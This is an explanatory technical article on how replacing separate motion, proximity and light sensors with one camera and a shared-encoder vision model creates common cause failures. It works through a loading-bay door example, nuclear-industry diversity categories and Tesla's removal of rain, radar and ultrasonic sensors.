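# Replacing motion, proximity and light sensors with one learned vision model: what happens to safety

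## What changes when one camera and one learned model replace several sensors

An automatic door, an office ceiling or a car usually has a separate sensor for each quantity it needs to measure, such as motion, distance or light, and each sensor responds to its own physical signal. Consolidation replaces several of these sensors with one camera, or one set of cameras, and one learned model that estimates the same quantities from the image. This saves parts and often yields richer information, but it also makes several safety functions depend on the same lens, image and software.

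Cars have gone furthest in replacing other sensors with cameras. Tesla decided in 2021 to drop radar (IEEE Spectrum, *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*), and researchers have since built networks such as GeoUP, which estimates distances, detects objects and maps occupied space from a car's surround cameras (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving*). In buildings, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Image Processing Occupancy Sensor* (2016) reported the number and location of occupants as well as the light level. Klotz and Nayar (2026), in *An Eternal Irradiance Camera*, used a sphere with 49 light detectors to work out which desks were occupied, whether a door was open and which lamps were on. For industry, *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* lists commercial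 products, including one from the company Eyyes that recognises people and vehicles to avoid collisions. *M2H-MX* (2026) describes a network that maps its surroundings in real time from a single camera, and household robots and indoor drones need a similar map. Drone makers are interested too. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who tested distance-estimating networks in *What the Averages Hide*, work at Antigravity, the drone brand of the camera company Insta360.

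### How the separate sensors work

A passive infrared motion sensor responds to body heat and emits nothing itself. A lens divides the room into zones and focuses each one on a pyroelectric element, which produces a voltage when its temperature changes. When someone walks from zone to zone, the signal rises and falls, and the circuit treats that change as motion. Many designs wire two elements in opposition so that their signals cancel out when the whole room warms. *The State-of-the-Art of Sensors and Environmental Monitoring Technologies in Buildings* gives a price of $20 to $65 and a response time as short as half a second.

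Infrared motion sensors detect change, so they can miss a person who keeps still. Taylor, Blitzer and Beeson (2022), in *Presence Detection in Connected Lighting Systems*, tested infrared sensors in classrooms and offices at a design school in New York. All 11 systems that reached the sensitivity test kept the lights on for someone making moderate hand and arm movements, but only seven did for finger movements. Infrared sensors also need a clear line of sight, so a partition or a swinging door can hide a person.

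A proximity sensor detects a nearby object without touching it, and the common kinds do this by emitting energy. An ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse of sound too high to hear and times the echo. Sound travels about 343 metres a second in air, so an echo that returns after 11.7 milliseconds comes from a surface two metres away. Taylor and colleagues describe a variant for lighting control that detects a moving surface by the shift in pitch it causes and needs no line of sight. Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and measures speed and angle as well as distance. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, rate radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient in bad weather, although waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce echoes from objects that do not exist.

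An active infrared sensor shines a beam at a receiver and reports an obstruction when the light stops arriving. Other versions detect light reflected by the object. The transmitter usually pulses at a few kilohertz, and the receiver responds only to light pulsing at the same rate, which filters out most stray light.

A light curtain guards a dangerous machine with a field of light. According to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, the machine brakes as soon as any part of the body interrupts the field, and it will not start a cycle until the field is clear. How far the curtain must stand from the machine depends on how fast the machine stops and how fast a hand moves. If a press takes a quarter of a second to stop, a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 40 centimetres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far away.

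A photocell measures only light. In the cadmium sulphide type, electrical resistance rises as the light dims, and a circuit switches the lamps on when the resistance passes a set value. The reading depends heavily on where the photocell is placed. Rayzeek, a vendor of such sensors, notes that a ceiling beam may shade a spot that is otherwise ideal for detecting motion, while a photocell near a window measures daylight far better.

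Separate sensors were never fully independent. Nearly all the devices that Taylor and colleagues examined combined motion and light sensing in one housing, where a single power supply failure could disable both. But the two sensors still measured different signals, body heat and visible light.

### How a vision model estimates the same quantities

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. The learned model has to calculate presence, distance and light level from that data.

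To detect presence, engineers train a network on images in which annotators have outlined every person. The network returns a position and a score for each likely person, and the system reports those whose score passes a threshold. Because the network recognizes people by their appearance, it can find someone who is standing still. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory presented this as a main advantage over infrared and ultrasonic motion sensors.

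Distance is harder to measure with a single camera, because the network has to infer it from cues such as perspective, shading and familiar sizes. Two cameras set well apart can triangulate it from the shift of an object between the two views. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) traces the modern single-camera method from Eigen and colleagues, whose network computed a distance for every pixel of one photograph, to large models trained on vast and varied data. More data reduces the ambiguity in these cues but does not remove it. Leaf Jiang, who heads the 3D-vision company NODAR, told IEEE Spectrum that an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25 can look alike in an image. *DfD-GS* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a physical cue, the blur of out-of-focus surfaces, to what the network has learned.

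Jiang and colleagues tested how often networks that infer distance from photographs go badly wrong. They ran 11 recent networks on 4,406 photographs of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, and counted an image as a failure when the estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%. Average scores hid many of these failures. One network, MoGe-3, had almost the same average score on two sets of photographs but failed on 0.3% of the images in one and 5.5% in the other.

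In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only its scale was wrong. It is almost impossible to tell from an image of a blank wall whether the wall is one metre away or five. For 10 of the 11 networks, the average scale error was larger when the photograph showed an empty table than when the table had objects on it. A swept concrete floor is probably similar to the empty table. But these photographs came from many cameras in many places, and a fixed camera at a known height is an easier case. One known length can in principle correct a scale error, but only if the error stays the same from one image to the next.

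A dim room and a bright room can produce similar pictures, because most cameras lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal when the scene darkens. A model that replaces a light sensor therefore needs the exposure settings, or it has to learn other signs of how much light there is. Those signs can be slight. In *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels* (2025), a camera with eight specially shaped pixels could detect which of five lights in a room were on as people moved about, even though none of the lights was in its direct view.

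### One network, several outputs

Engineers usually train one network to estimate several quantities, rather than a separate network for each, because much of the work is common. A shared part, the encoder, turns the pixels into a compact description of the scene, and several smaller parts, the heads, each turn that description into one kind of answer. *AurigaNet* (2026), a driving network, has one encoder and three heads, for drivable road, traffic objects and lanes. The paper lists less redundancy as a benefit of such designs, meaning less duplicated computation, whereas in safety engineering redundancy is a form of protection.

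Heads attached to the same encoder tend to do badly on the same cases. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, trained small heads on 11 ready-made encoders and compared, case by case, how well they outlined polyps, tumours and other structures in medical images. Scores from heads on the same encoder, or on two closely related ones, correlated at 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. For the other pairs, the correlation was 0.23 to 0.68. These heads all did the same job, whereas the heads of a consolidated sensor do different jobs, so only the direction of the effect carries over to a door or a car, not the size of the correlations.

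*Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some of it even when the jobs differ. The proof starts from a network in which random disturbances hit the encoder and each head separately. Write H₁ and H₂ for the uncertainty of two heads' answers and z for the encoder's output. The covariance of H₁ and H₂, a measure of how far they vary together, splits into two parts:

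Cov(H₁, H₂) = E[Cov(H₁, H₂ | z)] + Cov(E[H₁ | z], E[H₂ | z])

Once z is fixed, the disturbances in the two heads are independent, so the first part is zero and the rest comes from the encoder. This result concerns uncertainty rather than error, and it assumes that the heads exchange no information. Some designs do connect them. *M2H* (2025) passes features between its branches for object class, distance, edges and surface direction, and in the network of Xu and colleagues the detection head receives position information derived from distance. These connections can carry an error from one output to another, in addition to the effect of the shared encoder.

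Damage to the image affects every output of the model. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) tested one model with five outputs on photographs corrupted with noise, blur and weather effects. Heavy random noise roughly doubled the error in estimated surface direction, from 16.52 to 33.42. Among the kinds of blur, zoom blur was the main cause of failure across tasks. Performance declined gradually, which gives a system more chance to catch the problem than a sudden drop would.

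### The loading-bay door and the language of safety

In this constructed example, a powered loading-bay door at a warehouse has three sensors. An infrared motion sensor above the opening stops the door when someone walks beneath it. An ultrasonic proximity sensor stops the door when something is closer to the sensor than the floor is. A photocell switches on the lamps at dusk. The owner then replaces all three with one overhead camera and one neural network, which has separate outputs for people, distance and light.

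Safety engineers describe such a system in terms of channels. A channel is the whole path from a physical signal, through sensor and processing, to a safety decision. The old door had two channels that could stop it. The other basic terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | An action that prevents a particular harm | The door stops before it strikes someone. |
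| Redundancy | More than one channel able to perform the same safety function | The infrared sensor and the ultrasonic sensor can each stop the door. |
| Diversity | Redundancy whose channels differ in physical principle, equipment, software or data, so that they tend to fail in different conditions | A person who stands still escapes the infrared sensor but still returns an echo. |
| Independence | The failure of one channel does not change the probability that another fails | A cracked infrared lens leaves the ultrasonic sensor as likely to work as before. |
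| Common cause failure | The failure of two or more channels or functions from one cause | A power cut disables both sensors at once. |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The owner argues from test records that the door is safe for staff on foot, by day and by night. |

Safety functions are a formal concept in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, describes a process in which the developer first analyses the hazards and then decides which functions are needed to keep the risk at an accepted level. For the door, that analysis yields "stop before contact" rather than "detect motion", because detecting motion is only a means of knowing when to stop.

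The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines diversity as requiring two or more independent systems with different attributes, such as different working principles or manufacturers. The entry in Electropedia (2014), the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is broader and requires only different ways of achieving an objective. Both present diversity as a defence against common cause failure. Under the IAEA's definition, two outputs of one network hardly count as diverse, since they are not independent.

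Diverse equipment can still share a cause of failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* illustrates this with alarm clocks. Several clock radios are redundant, but one power cut stops them all. A wind-up clock and a battery-powered phone would keep working. All of them still fail if the owner sets each one to 7 pm instead of 7 am, and having someone else set some of the alarms guards against that. Two channels are independent when the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. If each channel misses one person in 100, two independent channels together miss one in 10,000. Two channels that always fail on the same occasions miss one in 100, the same as a single channel.

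### How a wrong light reading disables both detectors

Suppose the old photocell reads too bright at dusk, perhaps because a lorry's headlights are shining on it. The lamps stay off and the loading bay is dim, which is uncomfortable and might make someone stumble on the ramp. But the door still stops for a person in its path, because the infrared sensor still responds to body heat and the ultrasonic sensor to echoes.

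When one camera replaces all three sensors, the same headlights light up part of the picture and the network's light output comes out too high, so the lamps stay off. The rest of the image stays dark, and a worker in a navy jacket is hardly distinguishable from the floor. The score for "person" falls below the threshold, and the distance output, which uses the same dark pixels, gives the distance to the floor. Both outputs indicate a clear path, so the door comes down. A single error about light has caused two missed detections, which are failures to report someone who is there.

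The loop does not always run this way, because darkness becomes easier to detect as the evening goes on, and at some point the light output will probably switch on the lamps. The danger is mainly at intermediate light levels, when the picture is bright enough for the light output to leave the lamps off but too dark for the other two outputs to detect a person. The width of this range depends on the camera, the network and the thresholds. Automatic exposure may widen it by keeping the picture's average brightness steady while noise and motion blur increase.

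With the old door, the lamps were a convenience, and a blown fuse in the lighting circuit could wait for repair. With the camera, the lamps, their fuse and their wiring become part of the safety function that stops the door, because a correct light reading does not help if the lamps fail to come on.

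## Listing what each sensor contributed before it is removed

The old loading-bay door stayed safe in the dark because neither of its detectors needed light. The owner may never have written that down, since the drawings showed only a motion sensor and a proximity sensor. By listing what each sensor contributes while it is still in place, an owner can find such properties in time to provide them another way.

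### What to record

The inventory has a column for each sensor, with eight entries in each column. The entry for the quantity measured should give the physical quantity, not what the owner wants to detect. The owner wants to detect people, but an infrared sensor measures changes in heat radiation, which a warm forklift engine can also cause. The next entry is whether the sensor emits its own energy. A sensor that emits energy works in the dark, but another device's signal can interfere with it. Tesla's *Park Assist*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, says faulty readings can be caused by nearby equipment that generates ultrasonic waves. Wavelength matters because it determines which materials block the signal. Body heat is strongest at around 10 micrometres, a wavelength that window glass absorbs, so an infrared motion sensor cannot detect a person behind a glass panel, but a camera can.

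A sensor's range has a near limit as well as a far one. An ultrasonic transducer, for example, keeps vibrating briefly after each pulse, and if it does so for 1.5 milliseconds, an echo from anything closer than about 26 centimetres arrives too early to register. Response time is easiest to judge as the distance something moves before the sensor responds. A door closing at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres in the half second an infrared sensor may need, and 10 centimetres in the fifth of a second a camera system might need.

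The processing path runs from the sensor to the relay that stops the door and includes the power supply, wiring, processor and software. Brand names don't reliably show whether two paths use different hardware. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warns that two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. The guide also says it is hard to defend a claim that two programs on one computer are independent if only the operating system separates them.

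The last two entries are the conditions in which the sensor doesn't work and whether a failure can be detected from its output. Disconnecting the sensor shows whether a complete failure can be detected. A dead infrared sensor gives the same output as an empty bay. A dead ultrasonic sensor returns no echo, whereas a working one normally returns an echo from the floor, but the controller will detect the failure only if it is programmed to check for that echo. Cameras need such checks too. Tesla issued a recall, described in *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, to switch on the software that detects when one of the side cameras is blocked. The company saw no unreasonable risk in the meantime, because other cameras cover part of the same area.

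The table below applies these entries to the door. The figures are illustrative, and a real inventory would take them from data sheets and on-site measurements.

| | Infrared motion sensor (before) | Ultrasonic proximity sensor (before) | Photocell (before) | Camera and network (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Change in heat radiation between zones | Time until an echo returns | Brightness at one point | Brightness and colour at each pixel, from which the network estimates people, distance and light |
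| Emits energy | No | Yes, sound | No | No |
| Wavelength | 8 to 14 micrometres | 8.6 millimetres (40 kilohertz in air) | 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres | 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres |
| Range and blind zone | Up to 6 metres; blind behind partitions | 0.25 to 5 metres; blind outside a narrow cone | Only the spot where it hangs | Whole opening; blind behind anything opaque |
| Response time | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | Several seconds, so that a passing shadow does not switch the lamps | 0.2 seconds, longer in dim light |
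| Processing path | Analogue circuit to door relay | Timing chip to door relay | Threshold circuit to lamp switch | One processor and one network to both the relay and the lamp switch |
| Conditions that defeat it | A person standing still; air close to skin temperature | Soft or steeply sloping surfaces; other ultrasonic sources | Stray light; dirt | Darkness, glare, dirt, fog; people unlike those in the training images |
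| Failure shows itself | No | Yes, if the controller expects the floor's echo | Usually: lamps burn by day or stay off at night | A black picture does, if the software checks for it; a wrong estimate from a clear picture does not |

A supplier may describe the new system as three virtual sensors, for people, distance and light. If each had its own column in the table, the columns would differ in the quantity estimated and in some of the failure conditions. All three would show the same wavelength and processor, and all three would include darkness as a failure condition.

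### Functions that nobody wrote down

A sensor's declared functions appear in a drawing, manual or safety case, but it may also have undeclared functions, which are protections it provides although nobody specified them. At the door, the ultrasonic sensor's declared function is to stop the door when something is too close. It also detects people the infrared sensor can miss on hot afternoons, when the air is nearly as warm as skin and a person hardly stands out from the background. Where the motion sensor is a video device, a proximity sensor can likewise detect people it misses in the dark.

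A part's everyday name can also leave out one of its functions. In Tesla's service instructions for a combined rain and light sensor, the mechanic sprays water on the windscreen to check the wipers, then shines a bright light on the sensor to check that the touchscreen changes from night to day brightness. Anyone who removed this part as just "the rain sensor" would also lose the brightness adjustment.

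The practical way to find undeclared functions is to disconnect one sensor at a time and run through the situations that matter, in each kind of light and weather the door will meet. For the loading bay, with everything in working order, the results might look like this:

| Situation under the door | Infrared sensor | Ultrasonic sensor | Camera and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks through the sound cone, lamps on | Detects | Detects | Detects |
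| Person walks past outside the cone, lamps on | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Person stands still inside the cone, lamps on | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Person stands still outside the cone, lamps on | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Person walks through the cone in the dark | Detects | Detects | Probably misses |
| Person stands still inside the cone in the dark | Misses | Detects | Probably misses |

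The infrared and ultrasonic sensors both detect a person only when that person is walking through the ultrasonic sensor's cone. If a worker stops under the door to read a delivery note, only the ultrasonic sensor can detect them, and if they stand still just outside the cone, neither sensor can. The earlier figure of one miss in 10,000 for two independent channels therefore applies only to the walking case. For someone standing still inside the cone, the pair misses about one in 100, the same as the ultrasonic sensor alone.

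The camera does better than the old door in one row, where a person stands still outside the cone, which may well be how a common accident happens. It does worse in both rows where it is dark. An owner who compared only the number of sensors would miss both the gain and the loss.

### Sensors that each hold part of the information

*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "incomplete redundancy" for this kind of overlap. Several sensors together meet a safety requirement, but each contributes only part of the information, and how much those parts overlap changes with the surroundings. Cassel and colleagues propose giving each sensor an explicit responsibility and then arguing that the combination is sufficient.

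Their work came out of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the supplier Veoneer. According to the project's final report, *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), traditional safety methods either ignore redundancy or treat it as complete, so a backup counts only if it can do the whole job. That works for two identical pressure switches, but an analyst assessing a camera and a radar has to claim either too much redundancy or too little.

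As a remedy, the project proposed a safety contract for each sensor, stating what the sensor guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. Each contract would cover particular operating conditions and carry an automotive safety integrity level, the car industry's grade for how rigorously a safety requirement must be met. The system would also have to report its current sensing ability to the part that makes driving decisions. Warg reports that the project found no complete solution.

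Writing a contract for each of the door's sensors is useful even without a complete theory. The ultrasonic sensor's contract might be to report anything firm and roughly level that is nearer than the floor. The camera's contract might be to report any adult under the door, as long as the floor receives enough light. If the only light reading comes from the same camera, there is no independent check that this condition is met.

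Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, turn the idea into a test for removing or merging parts of a self-driving vehicle. They give each sensor a score q between 0 and 1 for each capability:

q = x × B × M × A

Here x is 1 if the sensor is present and 0 if it is not, B is its basic contribution to the capability, M is how well it works in the given conditions, and A is how much of it remains after a given fault. The scores of overlapping sensors combine as

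1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) …

Suppose, using invented scores for the door, that the infrared sensor scores 0.8 and the ultrasonic sensor 0.7 for a person walking through the cone in the dark. Together they score 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Suppose the camera has a basic contribution of 0.95, multiplied by a factor of 1 in daylight and 0.3 in the dark. It scores 0.95 in daylight, slightly more than the old pair, but 0.285 in the dark, about 30% of the old pair's score. The old door still scores 0.7, or 74% of its original capability, if the infrared sensor fails, while the new door drops to zero if the camera fails.

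A design passes only if the retained capability stays above a set minimum in every required condition and after every fault considered. It must also pass in each direction separately, because a vehicle can have plenty of sensing overall and too little on one side. Lower cost cannot make up for failing either check. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that the combined score is not a probability and does not assume independent sensors, so common causes of failure need a separate analysis. They tried the method on an invented vehicle with invented parameters. Designs that only deleted parts rarely passed. Moving or merging functions gave more acceptable designs, the best of which cut the modelled cost by 5.55%. The results are weak evidence about real vehicles, but the same order of work, safety first and savings second, applies to the door.

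### The six kinds of diversity in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when computers replaced the analogue circuits that shut down reactors. One software error could make redundant computers running the same program fail together. Preckshot therefore sorted diversity into six kinds and ranked the differences within each from strong to weak. An owner can use the ranking to check what diversity is lost when one vision model replaces several sensors.

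| Kind of diversity | Strongest form in the ranking | At the old door | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | Heat radiation and sound | Removed: every output uses the same visible light |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Pyroelectric element and ultrasonic transducer | Removed: one camera, one processor |
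| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Analogue circuit and digital timer | Removed: one image-based method |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | No software in one sensor, a short timing program in the other | Mostly removed: separate heads, common encoder |
| Functional | Different underlying mechanisms | One sensor stops the door on movement, the other on closeness | Weakened: two stopping rules remain, with the same input |
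| Human | Different companies | Two manufacturers | Removed: one team chooses the camera, the training images and the tests |

Signal diversity is probably the greatest loss. It ranks highest when different physical effects are used to sense different quantities, as with heat and sound. It ranks lower when the same effect is used for different quantities, as when pressure sensors measure both water level and flow in a reactor. The consolidated door has even less diversity, because the reactor still has a separate sensor for each quantity.

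Preckshot also explains why a good list of defeating conditions cannot replace signal diversity. In some accidents, the sensors that should respond give anomalous readings because the accident has changed how they work, or because events happened in an order nobody foresaw. Engineers cannot list such failures in advance, so Preckshot recommends having another signal that reveals the same danger. At the door, a burst of steam from a cleaning machine might turn the camera's picture white just as someone steps back from the steam. An ultrasonic sensor might or might not work in steam, but it would not fail for lack of contrast.

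The network's separate outputs for people and distance count for little as functional diversity under Preckshot's rules and the IAEA's definition, because they are not independent. Different software written by different people also gives less protection than it seems to. The guide cites sparse evidence that programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes.

Sixteen years later, NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) revised the list. It renamed human diversity "life-cycle diversity" so that readers would not think it meant different plant operators. It renamed software diversity "logic diversity" to include circuits that do the same work without a program. It also split equipment diversity into two categories, one for the manufacturer and one for the processor and its boards. Neither list has a category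 for training data, although a learned model depends heavily on it. Life-cycle diversity comes closest, because the people who build a system also choose its data.

The 2010 report addresses how much diversity is enough, which the original list left open. Plant owners had struggled with the older guide because it didn't specify which combinations the regulator would accept. The report groups acceptable combinations by technology, starting with fundamentally different technologies such as analogue and digital. It also includes a blank checklist that a door owner could adapt, with each line marked x for diversity the designers intended or i for diversity that is merely inherent in the design. The lines marked i deserve the closest attention before a replacement, because they record unplanned protection that people are unlikely to miss until it is gone.

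### How Tesla removed three kinds of sensor

Tesla is the best-documented case of consolidation in a mass-produced product, and it began with the wipers. *Tesla Deep Rain*, on the enthusiast site Tesla Info, reports that Tesla fitted an ordinary rain sensor, costing about a dollar, until late 2016. Such sensors usually shine infrared light into the windscreen and measure how much reflects back, which falls when drops on the outside let some of the light escape. Tesla then switched to a neural network that looks for rain in images from the driving cameras. Electrek reported that owners complained this was less accurate than a rain sensor.

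The one-dollar rain sensor contributed more than its price suggested. The camera method that replaced it failed in conditions that had little to do with rain. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work, recalled in a 2018 conference talk quoted by InsideEVs that the model at first mistook tunnels and smudges on the glass for rain. Tesla's engineers had to label large numbers of examples to correct it. A later network learned from more than a million images, according to a Tesla release note that Electrek reproduced, yet in May 2023 chief executive Elon Musk was still apologising for the wipers. More recently, TeslaMagz's *Tesla fixes automatic wipers with a new surround‑video vision system* reported that Tesla had moved from single pictures from one camera to video from all around the car.

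Tesla removed radar next. Electrek reported that from May 2021 Tesla built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar, relying on what it called camera vision and neural net processing. Tesla limited Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, to 75 miles an hour on these cars and made it keep a longer distance from the car ahead. The speed limit lasted until May 2022, according to Electrek. Teslarati reported that two other features might be inactive at delivery: Smart Summon, which drives an empty car across a car park to its owner, and a feature that steers a drifting car back into its lane. ArenaEV reported that the Model S and Model X lost their radar in 2022, and that a software update also stopped older cars from using the radar they still carried. An inventory of hardware alone would not have shown that these older cars had stopped using radar.

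For a few days in 2021 it was unclear what the cars without radar could still do. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, changed its listing to show them as lacking several active safety features, a group that includes forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, as Electrek explained. According to Teslarati, those features were still active. A published list of the cars' functions before and after the radar was removed would have made this clear.

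When Tesla began removing ultrasonic sensors from its cars in October 2022, it published a list of the features this would affect. Each car had 12 of the sensors in its bumpers, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*. Tesla said it would replace their input with an occupancy network, a model that uses camera images to map which space around the car is filled. Four features would be limited or inactive for "a short period of time": Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects; Autopark, which steers into a parking space; Summon, which moves the car forwards or backwards by phone; and Smart Summon.

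The features came back at very different times. Park Assist returned on 24 March 2023, after just under six months (release notes collected by Tessie, 2023). Autopark followed in 2024 with update 2024.2.11 (Shop4Tesla, *Software update for Autopark function finally available for Tesla vehicles without USS*). Actually Smart Summon, a new version of Smart Summon, arrived in September 2024, 23 months after the announcement (Electrek, *Tesla launches ‘actually smart summon’ or ‘ass’*, 2024). Plain Summon appears on a later Tesla feature list as Dumb Summon.

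InsideEVs' *Tesla's New 'Actual Smart Summon' Can Come To You* concludes from early videos that Actual Smart Summon worked far better than the 2020 version, which navigated with ultrasonic sensors. NHTSA later linked the new version to about 100 minor crashes without injuries and closed its inquiry, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*. Rebuilding one sensor's function in software can take six months or nearly two years, and the result can still be better than the original.

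Tesla also stated that its cars without radar had kept or improved their active safety ratings in the United States and Europe and did better at braking for pedestrians. These results are relevant to declared functions, but the statement does not break them down by light or weather, the conditions in which a radar's undeclared contribution would appear.

The old sensors on an unattended loading-bay door have to stay in service until the camera has taken over every function on the list. Tesla could sell a car without parking aids because a driver was there to look around, but an unattended door has nobody to do this. Cassel and colleagues likewise write that a driver-assistance system may switch off after a sensor failure because the driver can take over, but that a vehicle without a driver has no such fallback.

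Tesla's manual also shows how entries from an old sensor's list can remain after the sensor is replaced. The *Park Assist* page for cars with either kind of sensor warns about soft or sound-absorbing objects, walls that deflect the sensors' waves, and other ultrasonic equipment. The camera-only edition drops the last two warnings but keeps the one about sound-absorbing objects, which makes no sense for a camera. Its list of limitations includes heavy rain, snow and fog, but not darkness or glare. Whoever fills in the camera's column for the door should therefore start with an empty column rather than edit a copy of the ultrasonic sensor's.

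## Finding the causes that can make every function fail together

The owner's inventory has one column for the new camera where the old door had three, so anything that spoils the picture can spoil every output. A common cause analysis lists the specific causes. The analyst follows the signal from the lamps to the relay that stops the door and, at each stage, records what could corrupt it, which functions would fail and whether anyone would notice.

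### Following the signal through the new door

| Stage | A single cause | What fails at the door | Does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene light | The lamp fuse blows on a winter evening | People and distance; the light reading stays correct | To staff, yes; to the controller, only if it checks that the picture brightens after it switches on the lamps |
| Lens and window | Condensation on the camera's window | All three outputs | A thick film does; a thin one only softens the picture |
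| Image sensor | The chip overheats and its noise rises | People and distance first, light hardly at all | Yes, if the software measures noise |
| Image processing | The camera's driver crashes and repeats the last good picture | All three outputs | Only if the software checks for identical pictures |
| Power and clock | A weak power supply slows the processor, so results arrive late | All three outputs | A complete power failure does; a delay does only if each picture carries the time |
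| Shared network layers | The encoder gives a worker in a wet grey cape almost the same description as the wet floor | People and distance, possibly light | No |
| Training data and labels | The annotators never outlined people who were crouching | People, and probably distance if the network learned both from the same pictures | No, and tests on similar pictures miss it too |
| Software updates | A new version compresses the pictures more strongly | All three outputs, at every door that receives the update | Only if the owner repeats the acceptance test |

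A failure that the controller can detect is less dangerous, because the controller can hold the door open until someone fixes it. A frozen picture is among the worst camera faults because it can be hard to detect. Possenti and colleagues' software for imitating sensor faults models a crashed camera driver by repeating the last good picture. If that picture shows an empty bay, all three outputs indicate an empty bay until someone restarts the camera.

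A delay is harder to spot than a freeze, since the picture still moves. The same software can delay the picture by one to eight frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. At the longest delay, the controller acts on where people were 0.8 seconds earlier, and a door closing at half a metre a second travels 40 centimetres in that time.

Some faults affect only part of the picture. Dust on the image sensor leaves fixed dark spots, and a large one could permanently hide part of the threshold. A small crack in the lens may do little harm on a dry day, but it can let in moisture, and the crack and condensation then scatter light in patterns that change with the weather.

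Noise needs its own test because it consistently did more damage than the other kinds of corruption in the five-output experiments in *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction*. Averaged over all 15 kinds, the loss for a plain shared network grew from 1.9% at the mildest level to 17.5% at the most severe.

Ordinary image processing can also change a network's results, though studies disagree on how much. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of common change, including compression, brightness and contrast. The encoders were generally not robust. Their descriptions of the image shifted, and tasks that relied on those descriptions became less accurate. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports a milder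 effect. Two heads on one encoder withstood flipping, blurring and compression, and their accuracy fell smoothly as the changes grew. An owner can't tell in advance which result applies to the door, so even an update that changes only the camera's settings calls for a new test.

Errors in the training data are the hardest to find from inside the project. If the instructions to annotators left out crouching people, the test pictures probably leave them out too, and the network passes its tests anyway. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with this risk in its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In the paper's example, engineers train the radar, camera and lidar (laser distance measurement) channels on separate data sets.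 They also check the training and evaluation tools for errors, because one faulty tool could affect every channel.

### What a shared network adds to a shared lens

Condensation on a camera would affect both of two separate networks that use its images. But when the image is clear, the networks could make different mistakes, so one might be right when the other is wrong. A shared encoder removes much of that protection.

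*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) expresses the effect in a formula. Let q be the probability that a model built on a particular encoder gets a particular case wrong. Some encoders turn out better than others on that case, so q varies from one encoder to the next. If k models share one encoder and engineers train the rest of each model independently, the probability that all k are wrong is the average of qᵏ over the possible encoders. If each model has its own independently trained encoder, the probability is the average of q, raised to the power k. The first number is never smaller than the second:

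E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ

Suppose one encoder in ten always causes a miss when a worker wears a wet grey cape, and the other nine never do. Two models with separate encoders have a 1 in 100 chance of both missing the worker, while two models that share an encoder have a 1 in 10 chance. If every encoder were equally likely to cause a miss, sharing one would not make a joint miss more likely. The formula covers models that do the same job, so it can show how a person output and a distance output might fail together, but not how likely that is.

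After a missed detection, a supplier may collect more pictures and retrain only the head that detects people, because this is quicker than retraining the whole network. *Monoculture Robust Learning* warns that retraining the head generally cannot repair a blind spot in the shared part of the network. The owner should therefore ask which layers a fix has changed.

Some evidence suggests that an encoder that does poorly at one task tends to do poorly at others. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) compared 64 encoders on outlining trees and estimating distance with two cameras, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings for the two tasks. The paper presents this as a reason to share an encoder, since choosing one that suits the first task doesn't require sacrificing performance on the second. The safety risk is that a poor choice of encoder is likely to weaken both outputs.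 However, the correlation compares the encoders' overall rankings and doesn't show how often both outputs fail on the same picture.

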